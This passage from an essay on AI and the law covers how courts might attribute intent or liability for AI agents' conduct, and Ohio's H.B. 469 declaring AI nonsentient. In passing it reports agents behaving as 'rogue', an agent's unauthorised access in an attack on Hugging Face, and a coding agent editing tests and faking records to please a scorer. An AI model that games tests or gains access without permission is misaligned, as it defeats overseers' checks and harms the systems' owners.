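Hawley also called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour. That claim could matter more in law than any intent on the agents' part, because recklessness depends on what a person or company knew about a risk. The investigation Hawley cited did not establish when OpenAI learned what the agents were doing.

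### Intent as a legal tool

Hawley described paying for what you break as a standard doctrine of American law, but it has been less standard for software. Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent* that courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, and people harmed by it usually had to prove negligence. Courts have recently started to examine AI systems more as they would a product's design.

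The broader subject of their paper is how the law should treat intent. They argue that courts use intent to decide which promises are binding, who deserves punishment and who should bear a risk. On this *functional* view, a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one of these purposes without deciding whether the system really intends anything. They reject two other views, which they argue misunderstand what intent does in law. One is that AI can't have intentions because it has no mind, so the law must always trace an act back to some person's intention. The other is that sufficiently autonomous systems should become legal persons.

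The idea has precedents in contract law. In the 1954 case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale, whatever he had privately intended, because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes also allow software to form contracts without human supervision. The owner supplies the necessary intent by deciding to use the software for that purpose.

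Suppose the delivery business lets an agent buy tyres, and the agent accepts an offer for forty at a poor price. If the supplier had no reason to think the agent was exceeding its authority, the business would normally have to pay, whether or not the agent wanted tyres.

In criminal law, intent helps separate deliberate wrongdoing from accidents. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for state criminal laws, has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts can't observe these directly, so they infer them from the evidence. They also convict corporations, which have no minds, partly by combining what different employees knew.

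Gervais and Nay similarly propose attributing an AI's actions to the people or companies responsible for it, much as an employer answers for an employee. The AI would not become a legal person. For criminal cases, they suggest limited use of offences based on recklessness or endangering others.

The day before the Senate hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. Liu reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-access law and wants an injunction, not money. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". Under laws of this kind, liability often depends on whether someone knowingly gained access without permission. When an AI agent gains the access, a court may have to decide whose knowledge counts.

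The functional view leaves open some questions about what an agent was doing. When a court infers intent from conduct, it relies on what that conduct usually means in people. If an accountant falsifies her records, a jury can reasonably infer that she knew she had done something wrong. An AI agent that fakes a record might only be producing what it expects a scorer to accept. A court that applied the human inference to the agent would make the same error as a user who takes "I want to help you" at face value.

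Gervais and Nay ran one experiment on whether agents keep to an objective through a series of failures, and another on whether they develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Such tests can show that an agent is persistent or inventive, but a court might also need to know which of several possible goals the agent was pursuing.

Enforcing a contract can be fair even if nobody had the relevant intention, because it protects someone who relied on the contract. Punishing a company as a deliberate wrongdoer is harder to justify when the only "intention" came from a court's decision to treat its software's conduct as intentional. Gervais and Nay know that criminal liability for AI could turn into *strict liability*, which requires no fault, and this may be why they concentrate on recklessness.

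The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom they cite, start from the opposite assumption, that AI programs are risky agents without intentions. The law can deal with such agents by comparing conduct with what would be reasonable, as it does in negligence cases. This would work well for the coding agent, because a court could ask whether the developer kept rewarding edited tests after seeing them, without considering what the agent wanted. Freire and colleagues also prefer to avoid mental vocabulary and want regulation to preserve human accountability. People can therefore agree on who should be liable even if they disagree about whether AI has intentions.

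### An Ohio bill on what AI can never be

Essentialist ideas are easiest to find in bills that would define what AI is. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. AI systems could not legally be considered conscious or self-aware, and they could not marry, own property or serve as company directors.

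As of April 2026, the bill was still in the House Technology and Innovation Committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. Claggett, a Republican, chairs the committee, according to Fox News. He told reporters in November 2025 that amendments were coming, particularly to the definition of AI. The original definition covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions". Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that this would include spellcheckers and satellite navigation.

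*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports Claggett as saying that the bill tries to define what is sentient and "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He said that if a donkey could speak, "that does not make the donkey a human". He also contrasted AI with human beings, whom he believes God made in his own image.

Claggett's donkey resembles the surgically altered raccoon in Keil's stories. A donkey that learned to talk would still be a donkey, and by the same reasoning a machine that talks is still a machine. The argument is sound as a warning against inferring too much from fluent speech.

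But the comparison doesn't support the bill's declaration, because donkeys are sentient even though they aren't human. The example shows at most that talking wouldn't make an AI system human, which leaves open whether one could ever be sentient.

Scott noticed a related problem and suggested that the bill refer to consciousness instead of sentience. He reasoned that animals are sentient, but we don't let them make important decisions. By "consciousness" he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness, which are closer to what psychologists call agency. The bill already denies that AI has either sentience or consciousness, so it conflates whether a system can feel, whether it can reflect and whether it should have legal rights.

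A supporter might answer that the declaration is only a legal rule, and Claggett did tell Fox News that he wanted no doubt about the "legal status of AI, no matter how sophisticated". A legislature can settle legal status in advance, but "forever and always" sounds like a claim about what future systems will be able to feel, which legislation can't determine.

### Liability without the essence

Other states have bills with similar aims but different premises. Fox News reports that Missouri's H.B. 1462, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would also declare AI nonsentient. Utah has passed H.B. 249, which bars courts and public bodies from recognising nonhuman things, including AI, land, plants and bodies of water, as legal persons. This approach needs no theory of what AI is, because it denies personhood to nonhuman things without requiring proof that they are nonsentient. An Idaho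 bill from 2022 included language reserving personhood for human beings.

Existing law also separates legal personhood from sentience, since it grants personhood to corporations, which aren't sentient, but not to dogs, which are. Lawmakers could therefore ban AI personhood without finding that AI is nonsentient, and evidence that an AI system was sentient wouldn't automatically make it a legal person.

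Claggett's other aim is to stop people from avoiding responsibility by blaming a machine. He wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed", and this doesn't depend on sentience either. Under separate clauses of the bill, owners and users would be responsible for harm that an AI system causes, developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, and any attempt to hold the AI itself liable would be void. These rules would work the same way without the declaration about sentience, because an owner can be liable for harm done by something sentient, such as a guard dog that bites someone.

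The drafters took this more practical approach in another clause. A company could not escape liability just by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". The owner would still have to show that adequate safety measures were in place.

Deciding which human should pay is harder. TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI companies, opposes the bill and says product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. Scott disagrees because that law generally applies to physical goods, not software. He thinks extending it to software would significantly burden software companies and might be prohibitive for people who give their software away.

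The delivery company's wrong dates would be a difficult case under the bill. The company used the agent, so it would be responsible for any harm to its customers. The developer would be liable if rewarding edited tests counts as a defect in design, and might also be liable as an "owner", which the bill defines to include anyone who creates an AI system. The drafters seem to have had this sort of case in mind, since they defined "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed. But Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that the term appears nowhere else in the bill, so it does not affect whether such behaviour is a defect.
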